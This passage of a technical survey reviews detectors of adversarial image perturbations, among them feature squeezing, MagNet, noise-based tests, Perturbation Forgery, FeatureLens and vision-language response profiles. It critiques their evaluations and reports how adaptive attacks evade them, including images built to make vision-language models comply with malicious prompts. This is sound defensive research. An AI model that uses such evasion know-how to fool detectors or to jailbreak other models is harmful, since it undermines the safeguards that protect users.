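In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) built a detector that flags an image if filtering changes its predicted class. They thought rebuilding the original would be "very difficult, if not impossible", and aimed only for a stand-in that the model would put in the same class as the original.

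One filter divides the range of grey levels into equal intervals and gives all pixels in an interval the same value. Using fewer intervals removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. On ImageNet photographs perturbed by FGSM, the method caught 94% of the adversarial images with two intervals, but more than 40% of the images it flagged were false alarms. With ten intervals, it caught only 67%, but less than 5% of its flags were false. Two intervals worked much better on handwritten digits, which are already nearly black and white.

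The filter therefore adapts to the image's entropy, which rises as the grey levels become more varied. It uses two intervals if the entropy is below 4, four intervals if it is between 4 and 5, and six intervals if it is above 5. With six intervals, it also smooths the image, but keeps the unsmoothed value of any pixel that smoothing would move further from its starting value.

The detector caught 95% of about 21,700 adversarial images, and 98% of the images it flagged were adversarial. On photographs perturbed by FGSM, it caught 90% at a step of 1 grey level but only 79% at 2. Going by the published counts, it also flagged 8% to 9% of the clean photographs. It did worse on the larger perturbation probably because larger perturbations are more likely to survive the filter. By contrast, detectors that look for traces in the pixels usually do better as perturbations grow.

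Liang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack designed to make the model give the same wrong label before and after filtering. It succeeded on 67% of handwritten digits.

### Comparing the model's probabilities

A label can flip because of a tiny shift in the model's probabilities, or stay the same despite a large one. Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) introduced in *Feature Squeezing*, compares all the probabilities instead:

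score = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …

Here p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities the model gives each class for the suspect image, and q₁, q₂, … are its probabilities for the filtered, or "squeezed", copy. The score is 0 if the two lists are identical and 2 if the model is certain of one class before squeezing and of another afterwards. Half the score is the share of probability that has moved between classes.

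Suppose a model recognises only three animals:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph of a cat | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| The same, squeezed | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30 |
| Perturbed photograph of a cat | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | |
| The same, squeezed | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.50 |

The threshold for ImageNet was 1.2128, so the detector would pass the clean photograph and flag the perturbed one.

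Different filters suit different attacks, so Xu and colleagues combined several and used the highest score. One filter reduces the number of brightness values. With 4 bits per channel, only 16 values remain, spaced 17 levels apart. Pixel values of 118 and 120 both become 119, so a change of 2 disappears. But 127 becomes 119 and 129 becomes 136, so a change of 2 grows to 17. A second filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, and a third averages similar patches from a wider area.

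The threshold is set using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of them exceed it. It is high for ImageNet because squeezing can greatly change the predictions for clean photographs. For roughly one in twenty, it moved about 60% or more of the probability to other classes.

The combined detector caught 98.2% of successful adversarial images on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, but the rates varied greatly between attacks:

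| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Repeated FGSM | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 version | 100% | 91.5% |

Each figure is based on only about 50 images, but the pattern is nearly the reverse of the Fourier detector's, which caught FGSM easily and was almost useless against Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM perturbations had three times the L2 distortion of the Carlini-Wagner ones. A minimal perturbation leaves only faint traces in the pixels, but a filter can easily disrupt it, so the two kinds of detector might work well together.

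### Learning to reconstruct clean images

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) replaces the fixed filter with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Meng and Chen trained theirs only on clean images, so it should reproduce those well and perturbed images less well.

MagNet's first test measures the difference in pixels between the image and its reconstruction. This works poorly for small perturbations, so a second test compares the classifier's probabilities for the two versions, p and q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

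divergence = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Here m is the average of p and q for each class. Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Classifiers are often so confident that p and q are both close to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, which hides the difference between them. Meng and Chen therefore divided the classifier's raw scores by 10 or 40 before turning them into probabilities.

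Against ten attacks, MagNet succeeded on 92% to 100% of adversarial images on MNIST and 76% to 100% on CIFAR-10. An image counted as a success if MagNet detected it or if the classifier labelled its reconstruction correctly, so these figures are not detection rates. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that MagNet relies on detection for large perturbations and on reconstruction for small ones. That may be enough to protect a classifier, but not to tell whether an image has been perturbed.

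An attacker who knew the autoencoder could defeat the reconstruction completely. Meng and Chen responded by training eight autoencoders and choosing one at random, which raised accuracy from about 0 to 81%. Most of that gain arises because an attacker who prepares an image for one autoencoder guesses wrong seven times out of eight, and accuracy in those cases was about 92%. The experiment left out MagNet's detectors and did not test an attacker who prepared each image for all eight autoencoders at once.

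### Adding noise and watching the scores

A defender can also make a stand-in by adding random noise to the suspect image. This noisy copy is usually further from the original than the suspect image is, but the noise can disrupt the perturbation, which the attacker tuned to the exact pixel values of one image.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a test on this idea. A classifier calculates a raw score for each class before converting the scores to probabilities. The test takes the gap between another class's score and the predicted class's score, and measures how far noise moves that gap on average. It then compares the movement with what is normal for clean images and the same two classes:

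standardised movement = (movement − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose an image scores 9 for "dog" and 5 for "cat", and its scores average 8 and 6.5 when noise is added. The "cat" score minus the "dog" score rises from −4 to −1.5, a change of 2.5. If this difference rises by 0.3 on average for clean images labelled "dog", with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised change is (2.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 4.4. The test would flag the image even though its label is still "dog" after noise is added. This matters because Roth and colleagues found that noise alone did not generally restore the correct class.

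The PGD images were slightly further from the nearest class boundary than clean ones, at an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so closeness to a boundary does not explain the instability of adversarial images. Roth and colleagues suggest that they lie in narrow, cone-like regions surrounded by the correct class, so random steps tend to lead back towards it.

On CIFAR-10, with PGD limited to 8 grey levels, the test detected 94% to 99% of adversarial images, depending on the network, and wrongly flagged 0.2% to 1.4% of clean ones. On ImageNet, with a limit of 2 grey levels, it detected at least 99.6% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged at most 1.9% of clean ones. For Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, it detected 91.6% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean ones.

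Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that optimised each perturbation over 100 noisy copies of the image. The detection rate fell to between 71% and 81%, so the paper's claim that an informed attacker "cannot evade" the detector is too strong. A better attack might lower the rate further.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) applies a simpler version to medical images. Its classifiers output one number between 0 (healthy) and 1 (diseased). The detector adds noise to the image eight times, takes the median change in the output, and flags the image if that median exceeds twice the standard deviation seen in clean images. The noise level that worked best in general had a standard deviation of 0.03, or about 8 grey levels.

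For one network on children's chest X-rays, the detector caught about 99% of adversarial images from each of four attacks, with false-positive rates of 1.0% to 3.2%. Across three networks and three types of medical image, it caught 94.8% on average, with an average false-positive rate of 3.0%.

These results leave out failed attacks and images that the classifier got wrong even before the attack. When the researchers included all 624 test X-rays, the detector flagged 86.1% of the attacked images and 3.0% of the clean ones. The attacks also stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, which probably made their effect easier to undo. The paper presents resistance to adaptive attacks as a strength but doesn't test it. The attack that Roth and colleagues used would be an obvious one to try.

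### Comparing an image with its compressed copy

In *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025) use an ordinary JPEG2000 copy of the suspect image as the stand-in, although "compressive sensing" usually means rebuilding a signal from a small number of measurements. They feed the suspect image to one network and the copy to a second network retrained on compressed images.

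The method works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, it builds a profile of each class from the features that clean images produce in each network's last layer before the output.
2. It adds random noise to the suspect image to make a batch of slightly different versions.
3. For each network, it measures how far the batch's features lie from every class profile. This step uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks two sets of numbers together to judge whether they come from the same distribution.
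4. It calculates the L2 distance between the two networks' lists of results and flags the image if that distance exceeds a threshold.

The detection rates were 97% to 100% for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 50-class set of ImageNet pictures. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas call the method "attack-agnostic" because they designed it without modelling any attack and used one threshold per dataset for all attacks. But they also say they chose the threshold to give good results on adversarial images, so the attacks had some influence on it.

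They set the threshold so that every clean image passed, apparently using the same images as in the test. This guaranteed that there would be no false alarms, so the result doesn't predict the false alarm rate on new images. They did not test the detector against an adaptive attacker.

The FGSM result on CIFAR-10 is also puzzling, because the detector flagged every perturbed image even though most of them did not fool the network. The attack lowered the network's accuracy only from 86% to 63%. The detector must therefore respond to more than a changed label. Repeating the test with whole-number pixel values would show whether fractional values helped the detector.

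### Nine transformations, none reliable alone

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, compared nine ways of altering an image, including some that move pixels instead of filtering them. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a classifier's probabilities before and after each change. The table shows some of the results on ImageNet:

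| Transformation | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | Repeated FGSM | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction to 6 bits | 98% | 48% | 6% | 29% |
| Gaussian noise | 98% | 45% | 44% | 29% |
| Maximum filter | 96% | 71% | 88% | 21% |
| Horizontal flip | 99% | 80% | 41% | 12% |
| Rotation by −10° | 96% | 74% | 58% | 10% |
| Enlargement by 1.2 | 100% | 75% | 8% | 11% |

Nearly every transformation exposed Carlini-Wagner perturbations, but those from repeated FGSM often went undetected. The maximum filter, which replaces each pixel with the brightest in its neighbourhood, caught most of the repeated FGSM images but also flagged a fifth of the clean ones.

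The researchers then trained a small neural network, AdvJudge, on all nine divergences. It detected 94% of adversarial images, and 92% of its flags were correct, which implies a false-positive rate of about 8%. Its AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the best single transformation. However, they trained and tested AdvJudge on the same three attacks.

### What the comparison measures

A stand-in is only a guess at the original. Suppose a filter replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours:

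| Suspect row | Perturbation | Middle pixel after filtering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 110, 100, 110, 100 | none, real texture | 106.7 | −6.7 |
| 102, 98, 102, 98, 102 | alternately +2 and −2 | 99.3 | +2.7 |
| 104, 104, 104, 104, 104 | +4 everywhere | 104 | 0 |

The clean row produces the largest difference, and the largest perturbation produces none. A pixel comparison can miss smooth adversarial examples in the same way.

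A learned reconstruction also loses real detail. In an example from Meng and Chen, the perturbations had no prominent pattern, but the differences between the reconstructions and the clean originals were shaped like the pictured objects, because the autoencoder had removed part of each picture along with the perturbation.

Comparing the model's answers avoids some of this trouble, because lost texture doesn't matter if the answer stays the same. But the comparison measures how stable the answer is, not whether the pixels contain a perturbation. This is especially clear in the noise test, where the stand-in still contains the whole perturbation.

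A classifier's prediction can be unstable on a clean image too. AdvJudge gave one clean photograph a score of 0.998 out of 1 for being adversarial, mainly because flipping, shifting and rotating it changed the classifier's probabilities. Conversely, a perturbation can go undetected if its effect survives the transformation, or if the attacker aimed it at a different model and it never changed the prediction of the defender's model.

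## Detecting attacks the detector has not seen

A detector trained on known attacks may learn features specific to those attacks instead of features common to all adversarial perturbations. Results so far are mixed. SRNet, trained only on FGSM, detected three other attacks as well as it detected FGSM. But the detector based on natural-image statistics, trained on PGD with an L-infinity limit, missed most colour pictures perturbed by PGD with an L2 limit.

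In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, an early test of this kind, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector to the inner layers of a classifier and trained it on one attack at a time. The detector also recognised "similar and weaker adversaries" that it had not been trained on. The qualification is important because an attacker may choose a dissimilar attack.

Papers also use "unseen" loosely. A detector trained on a mixture of attacks and then tested on each one separately has already seen them all. *NeuroTrace* (2026), whose detector follows the computations inside a network, includes such a test but does not call it "attack-agnostic". *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a stricter test that withholds whole attacks from training. Its detector was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate on Carlini-Wagner and three other withheld attacks, while two of the four older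 detectors in the comparison did little better than guessing on most of these attacks. But the new detector's accuracy and true-positive rates imply that it also flagged 5% to 11% of clean images.

### Fifty-one measurements and a small classifier

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, reduce each image to 51 numbers and leave the decision to a small classifier, which has less opportunity to memorise the exact pattern of one attack. The numbers fall into four groups:

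- Nine describe the Fourier spectrum. They include the shares of low, middle and high frequencies, the strength of the high ones, and the spectrum's entropy.
- Thirty-nine describe how steeply brightness changes at each pixel and in which direction. Three of these are the average steepness, its standard deviation and its entropy, and the other 36 are a histogram of directions.
- Two describe the density of edges and the average response to a set of striped texture filters.
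- One is a distance between the image and a reference set of normal images.

Directions might help because some perturbations scatter them. In a patch of sky that brightens by one grey level with each pixel to the right, the brightness changes in the same direction everywhere, so the whole patch falls into one part of the histogram. If a perturbation raises or lowers each pixel by 1, the step to the right becomes −1, 1 or 3, and the step downwards becomes −2, 0 or 2, so the directions spread across the histogram. A smooth perturbation would leave them almost unchanged.

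Yang and colleagues tried three classifiers: a support vector machine, a small neural network, and XGBoost, which adds up the results of 100 small decision trees. The adversarial images came from FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks and from DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. With 3,000 clean and 3,000 adversarial images per attack, XGBoost was at least 99.5% accurate when trained and tested on the same attack. They report accuracy, F1 and AUC instead of detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, but the FGSM scores imply that XGBoost wrongly flagged about 0.3% of clean images and the support vector machine about 4%.

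The table gives some of XGBoost's results when the attacks differed:

| Training attack | Test attack | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | PGD | 99.4% | 0.999 |
| PGD | Carlini-Wagner | 91.6% | 0.998 |
| PGD | DAmageNet | 91.9% | 0.997 |
| Carlini-Wagner | DAmageNet | 89.8% | 0.993 |

In the last three rows, the AUC is very high but the accuracy is much lower. The detector scored nearly all adversarial images above the clean ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Assuming it flagged as few clean images as in the first experiment, the detector trained on PGD missed about one Carlini-Wagner image in six. A threshold chosen from clean images alone might catch most of the missed images.

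XGBoost's average accuracy across the test sets ranged from 92.4% after training on FGSM to 98.1% after training on DAmageNet. These averages are slightly inflated because they include a mixed test set that contains the training attack. The paper says DAmageNet was used only for testing, but it reports results for detectors trained on it.

Removing FeatureLens's 14 least useful measurements reduced its performance by about 5%. XGBoost's decisions depended most on the share of middle frequencies, the entropy of the spectrum, the entropy of the brightness changes and one of the 36 direction ranges. FeatureLens therefore relies on much the same information as the Fourier detector that was nearly useless against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10. Larger images or stronger perturbations may explain why FeatureLens performed better. It might also have performed better if the researchers processed the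 clean and adversarial images differently, a problem DDE Lab warns of in steganalysis.

The paper also offers a proof that a linear classifier can use these measurements to separate clean images from adversarial ones. The proof constructs a boundary between one image and its adversarial version, so it does not show that a single boundary works for every pair. A defender would also need the clean original to construct the boundary for a given pair.

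In the final experiment, FeatureLens was tested on images designed to make vision-language models comply with malicious prompts. Its accuracy was 86.8% when perturbations were limited to 16 grey levels, 92.4% at 32, 94.8% at 64, and 98.2% with no limit. Even the smallest limit is large compared with most in this field. It is unclear whether the attack was new to the detector, because Yang and colleagues describe the classifier as already trained but split these images into training and test sets. None of the three experiments included compressed images or an attacker who knew the detector.

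### The distance from one image to many

The last of the 51 measurements uses the maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic that Grosse and colleagues applied to batches. It may seem odd to calculate a distance between distributions for a single image, but the formula still works if one of the two sets has only one member. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

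squared distance = A − 2B + C

A is the average similarity over all pairs of reference images, including each image paired with itself. B is the average similarity between the suspect image and the reference images, and C is the suspect image's similarity to itself. A common measure of similarity is exp(−d² / 2s²), which equals 1 for identical measurements. Here d is the distance between two images' measurements, and s sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows.

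Suppose each image has just one measurement, three clean reference images measure 10, 11 and 12, and s is 1. A is then 0.633 and C is 1:

| Suspect image | B | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Measures 11 | 0.738 | 0.633 − 1.475 + 1 = 0.158 |
| Measures 14 | 0.049 | 0.633 − 0.098 + 1 = 1.535 |

A and C are the same for every suspect image, so the ranking depends only on B. The calculation therefore measures how much the image resembles a set of clean ones. Even the most typical image has a distance above zero, so the defender has to learn what distance is normal from other clean images.

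The choice of measurements matters, since Carlini and Wagner found that the original batch test failed on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images. Researchers are still improving the batch version, and *USAD* (2026) tests adversarial images in groups of 50.

EPS-AD, the detector of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, gets more information from one image by adding noise to it at many strengths. A diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, then estimates how each noisy copy would have to change to look more natural. EPS-AD averages these estimates and uses the result as the image's measurements in the formula above. Averaging is necessary because the estimates for clean and adversarial images overlapped considerably at any single noise strength.

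### Training on invented perturbations

Another approach is to train the detector on perturbations that no existing attack has produced. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that different attacks produce perturbations with similar distributions. If so, random variations on one known attack's perturbations might also cover those of other attacks.

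The argument for this idea shows that the perturbations from different attacks are all small, but it does not establish whether they share anything that distinguishes them from camera noise. If no perturbation changes a pixel by more than a limit ε, the distribution of each attack's perturbations is within ε of no perturbation at all, and the distributions for any two attacks are within 2ε of each other. The same is true of harmless noise below that limit, so the case for the method depends on its experiments.

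Perturbation Forgery trains a detector in four steps:

1. It perturbs 1,000 images with FGSM and subtracts the originals. It then calculates the average perturbation and a covariance table, which describes how the pixel changes vary together.
2. For each batch of training images, it randomly alters the average and the table, and draws new perturbations from the result.
3. It restricts each perturbation to selected parts of the picture and adds it to a clean image.
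4. It trains a general-purpose image network to tell these images from untouched ones.

The third step prepares the detector for attacks that use image generators. These attacks tend to change mostly prominent objects and fine detail, whereas FGSM changes the whole picture. The method therefore selects regions that stand out visually or strongly influence a classifier, and keeps only the pixels on edges within them.

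Wang and colleagues tested it on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a limit of 4 grey levels for attacks that accept one. The table compares its AUC with that of EPS-AD:

| Attack | Type | Perturbation Forgery | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Gradient | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| AutoAttack | Mostly gradient | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| CDA | Image generator | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| TTP | Image generator | 0.968 | 0.700 |
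| M3D | Image generator | 0.936 | 0.727 |
| Diff-Attack | Diffusion model | 0.922 | 0.470 |
| Diff-PGD | Diffusion model | 0.922 | 0.151 |

EPS-AD is slightly better against gradient attacks but fails against attacks that use diffusion models. Its AUC of 0.151 means it usually rated the adversarial image as more natural than the clean one. This is probably because Diff-PGD uses a diffusion model to make its images realistic, and EPS-AD uses one to judge them. EPS-AD is also much slower, taking about 4 seconds per image compared with 0.05.

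Without the restriction to edges, the AUC of Perturbation Forgery fell sharply, to 0.523 for Diff-Attack and 0.555 for Diff-PGD. It hardly changed for CDA, whose perturbations spread across the whole image.

On photographs of faces, the AUC was 0.989 for a gradient attack, and 0.976 and 0.922 for two attacks that alter make-up. It was 0.9999 for stickers, glasses and masks designed to fool face recognition. Unlike a faint perturbation, these objects are visible and cover part of the face. A test on people wearing ordinary glasses and masks would show whether the detector responds to the attack or just to the object.

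The attacks based on image generators are a demanding test because the only real adversarial examples the detector was trained on came from FGSM. The gradient attacks are less demanding, since most are iterative versions of FGSM. The experiments don't include DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, which were the hardest attacks for several pixel-based detectors to catch.

The supplement to *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate only for gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, where they range from 97.6% to 98.7%. It also shows that the detector detects stronger perturbations better than weaker ones. When trained at 4 grey levels, the detector had an AUC against PGD on the ImageNet subset of 0.999 at 8 grey levels but 0.951 at 2. Training at both 2 and 4 raised the AUC at 2 to 0.991.

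Wang and colleagues also tried attacks on CIFAR-10 that targeted the detector and the classifier together, and the AUC fell to between 0.902 and 0.918. They call this robust, but the attacks used a fixed weighting between the two goals and only ten steps, so an attacker who varied the weighting or took more steps might do better.

### New images as well as new attacks

A Perturbation Forgery detector trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUC of only 0.40 to 0.43 on the ImageNet subset, which is worse than guessing, although it had detected the same attacks well on CIFAR-10. Training on both datasets brought the AUC back above 0.99. Unfamiliar images may therefore be as much of a problem for a defender as unfamiliar attacks. Perturbation Forgery resized all images to a standard size but did not test whether a perturbation remains detectable after someone else has resized or compressed the file.

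The adversarial-image detector in *ForensicsSAM* did much better on unfamiliar images. It was trained on two collections of real and forged photographs with a single attack, repeated FGSM with momentum carried from one step to the next. The tests used ten other collections and three additional attacks, with perturbation limits of 8 and 12 grey levels. Average accuracy was at least 99.8% for every attack. The detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of clean images on average, and 1.2% in the worst collection.

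There are two reasons for caution. Every attack targeted the same model, the image encoder of the Segment Anything system, so the perturbations may share a signature that comes from this target rather than from attacks in general. The researchers also resized all photographs to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Enlarging a smaller photograph makes neighbouring pixels unusually similar, so a perturbation calculated at the new size would be easy to detect.

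The detector in the ForensicsSAM paper kept its accuracy of 99.9% when an attacker tried to fool it. This is a mild test, because the attacker targeted the public network the detector was built from, not the finished detector. The paper's experiments with compression, blurring and resizing measured how well ForensicsSAM located forgeries, not how well it recognised adversarial images.

### Responses to seventy prompts

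The detectors so far in this section mostly look for traces in the pixels. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) instead use a CLIP-style model to score how well the image matches 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants.

The attacker in these experiments tries to change which class label matches the image best. A perturbation that makes a ship match "a photo of a bird" may succeed without giving the 70 other prompts the scores that a real bird would produce. The detector looks for such irregularities using 43 numbers, which measure:

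- how strongly and how evenly the image matches the prompts in each category;
- whether prompts with similar meanings receive similar scores;
- how far the scores in the two strongest categories are from those of clean images, using the same kind of distance as NIQE;
- how much the scores change after a small shift, a mild blur or a slight change in contrast.

A small neural network makes the final decision. The test of small changes resembles feature squeezing, but it compares responses to general prompts instead of the probabilities of a classifier's own labels. Adding this test improved detection the most. For PGD on CIFAR-10, at a 5% false-positive rate, the category measurements alone caught 74.1% of adversarial images. Adding the test of small changes raised this to 88.3%, and the full set of measurements caught 92.9%.

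Those figures are for an attack included in training. To test unseen attacks, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detector on PGD alone and tried four others, using three image collections and three versions of the model. The AUC ranges were:

| Unseen attack | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM with momentum | 0.924 | 0.995 |
| AutoAttack | 0.922 | 0.998 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.904 | 0.987 |
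| Flow | 0.901 | 0.966 |

Flow is the most unusual of these attacks because it slightly warps the picture instead of adding to its pixel values. There is no obvious reason why a detector trained on PGD would recognise warping from the pixels. But both attacks disturb the model's responses, so measuring those responses has an advantage over looking for traces of the attack in the pixels.

The perturbations were fairly large, with PGD limited to about 8 or 10 grey levels. The full detector, which uses 43 numbers, also sometimes did worse than a simpler test. On Tiny-ImageNet, with one version of the model, checking the model's confidence in its top label gave an AUC of 0.995 for Carlini-Wagner. The full detector's AUC was 0.917, even when it had trained on that attack.

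When the attacks were also designed to evade the detector, its AUC fell to between 0.769 and 0.860, depending on the attack and the image collection. The detector still did better than four others that look for unusual positions in the model's internal representation of images.

The attacks targeted the same model that the detector's measurements came from, so the detector could miss a perturbation aimed at a different model, as with the comparisons that use a stand-in. Unusual or heavily compressed clean images might cause false alarms, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave such images to future work.

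## What a clean original adds

A defender who holds the clean original x can subtract it from the suspect image x' to obtain the perturbation, δ = x' − x. If both files store whole grey levels, the result is exact. Any nonzero value shows that the image has changed, its position shows where, and its magnitude shows by how much. Subtraction also cancels textures such as fur and gravel, which could otherwise hide the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues remark that a person with both images can always see the perturbation after isolating it.

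The form of the perturbation doesn't matter either. Subtraction reveals even a uniform shift in brightness, which a local filter misses.

However, subtracting the original does not show why the picture was changed. A publisher may have sharpened it or added an invisible watermark. Even an optimised, imperceptible perturbation can be harmless. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, which adds one to a picture before publication so that a platform can recognise altered copies more reliably. Anyone who compared the published picture with the original would find this perturbation, even though it was not an attack.

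Subtracting the original from the suspect image doesn't show how the change affects a model. Early experiments on handwritten digits showed that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, so the defender has to run the model on both images.

Subtracting a supposed original from the suspect image cannot prove that the original was clean. If both contain the same perturbation, the difference is zero. If only the original contains it, the difference is the same as if only the suspect image did, but with the signs reversed.

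### One grey level, with and without the original

Suppose an attacker raises or lowers each pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image by one grey level, choosing the direction independently for each pixel. A defender who has the exact original can compare the two images and see that all 50,176 pixels differ by one level.

Without it, the defender can only predict each pixel from its neighbours and study the residuals. Suppose the clean image's residuals have a standard deviation of 5 grey levels, and therefore a variance of 25. Variances of independent changes add up, so the perturbation raises the variance from 25 to 26, or by 4%. (This ignores the perturbation's smaller effect on the predictions.)

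A variance measured from n independent values that follow a bell curve has a relative sampling error of √(2/n), which is about 0.6% for 50,176 pixels. A defender who knew the clean image's variance would therefore easily spot a 4% increase, which is more than six times that error.

But the defender doesn't know the clean variance, and photographs differ from one another by far more than 4%. A variance of 26 could also come from a clean photograph with a standard deviation of 5.1. In the earlier example of sky and gravel, the variances differed by a factor of more than 1,000. Even in a fairly uniform collection, where the variance is typically within a factor of 1.6 of the median, a detector relying on the 4% increase would have an AUC of only about 0.52. Larger images would not help much, because they reduce the sampling error but not the differences between photographs.

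Reference-free methods therefore need a quantity that responds differently to a perturbation than to ordinary texture, and relations between pixels can provide one. Suppose the residuals of neighbouring pixels have a covariance of 15, which means that they tend to rise and fall together:

| | Variance | Covariance of neighbours | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 25 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Clean image with 2% more contrast | 26 | 15.6 | 0.60 |
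| Perturbed image | 26 | 15 | 0.58 |

Extra contrast raises the variance and covariance of neighbouring pixels in proportion, so their correlation stays the same. Independent changes to each pixel raise only the variance, so the correlation falls. The correlation also varies between clean photographs, so steganalysis combines hundreds or thousands of such relations between pixels. An attacker who shifts neighbouring pixels together can preserve many of these relations, but cannot hide the change from someone who has the original.

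### Identifying the attack from its pattern

The exact perturbation can also show which attack produced it. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) trained an image network to identify both the attack and its strength. They used four attacks at four strengths each: FGSM, PGD with an L-infinity limit, PGD with an L2 limit, and Square, which alters random square regions. They also included a visible adversarial patch, making 17 possible answers, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

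| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact perturbation | 99.4% |
| Suspect image minus a JPEG copy of itself | 85.1% |
| Suspect image minus a compressed-sensing reconstruction | 55.4% |
| Suspect image alone | 54.8% |

The difference between the first and last rows exaggerates the value of the original. The JPEG copy that stands in for the original is made from the suspect image, so the suspect image must contain enough information for 85% accuracy, even if the network didn't learn to extract it unaided. Training on the images alone was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points across four runs.

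A clean original helps more when perturbations are small. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four more L2 limits, mostly smaller than the existing ones, accuracy fell to 97.2% with the exact perturbation and to 72.1% with the JPEG method. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021) also reports that attacks are easier to identify from the image and the perturbation together than from the image alone. Defenders don't normally have the perturbation, so the paper's method trains a network to estimate it.

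Nicholson and Emanuele's network chose only between attacks and never had to recognise a clean image, so its accuracy is not a detection rate.

### PSNR and SSIM

Researchers often summarise the difference between two images with a single number. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared pixel changes:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

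Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change. Changing every pixel by 1 grey level gives 48.1 decibels, and changing every pixel by 8 gives 30.1. For images of a fixed size, PSNR is L2 distortion on a reversed logarithmic scale.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness and texture of the two images in small windows:

SSIM = (2ab + C₁) / (a² + b² + C₁) × (2c + C₂) / (s² + t² + C₂)

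Here a and b are the average brightness of the window in each image, s and t are the standard deviations, and c is the covariance between the two images. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. For pixel values from 0 to 255, they are usually about 6.5 and 58.5. The final score is the average over all windows.

Suppose an attacker raises or lowers every pixel by 8 grey levels, without changing the average brightness and in a pattern unrelated to the picture:

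| | Flat window | Textured window |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation when clean | 1 | 25 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |
| SSIM | 0.49 | 0.95 |

PSNR is the same in both windows because it depends only on the size of the changes. SSIM is much lower in the flat window, where the perturbation is large relative to the natural variation. Here SSIM is closer than PSNR to what a person would notice, but that is not always the case.

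### Comparing the measures with human judgement

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, tested how well such measures agree with human ratings. They applied twelve attacks, many at several strengths, to 400 photographs with subjects ranging from fur and grass to sky and walls. They kept 10,586 pairs in which the adversarial image fooled the classifier InceptionV3. Sixty observers rated the pairs, with 15 rating each one.

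The observers saw the clean original on the left and the adversarial image on the right. Those who noticed a difference within five seconds rated how annoying it was, on a scale from 0 to just under 80. The others looked at a greyscale map of the difference, amplified up to 20 times. A perturbation scored 80 if it was visible at 5 times its strength, 95 if it was visible only at 20 times, and 100 if it remained invisible even then. Liu and colleagues divided the average score by 100, so a score near 1 means a well-hidden perturbation. The averages covered every level of the scale except the highest, which supports the remark that people can see a perturbation once they have isolated it.

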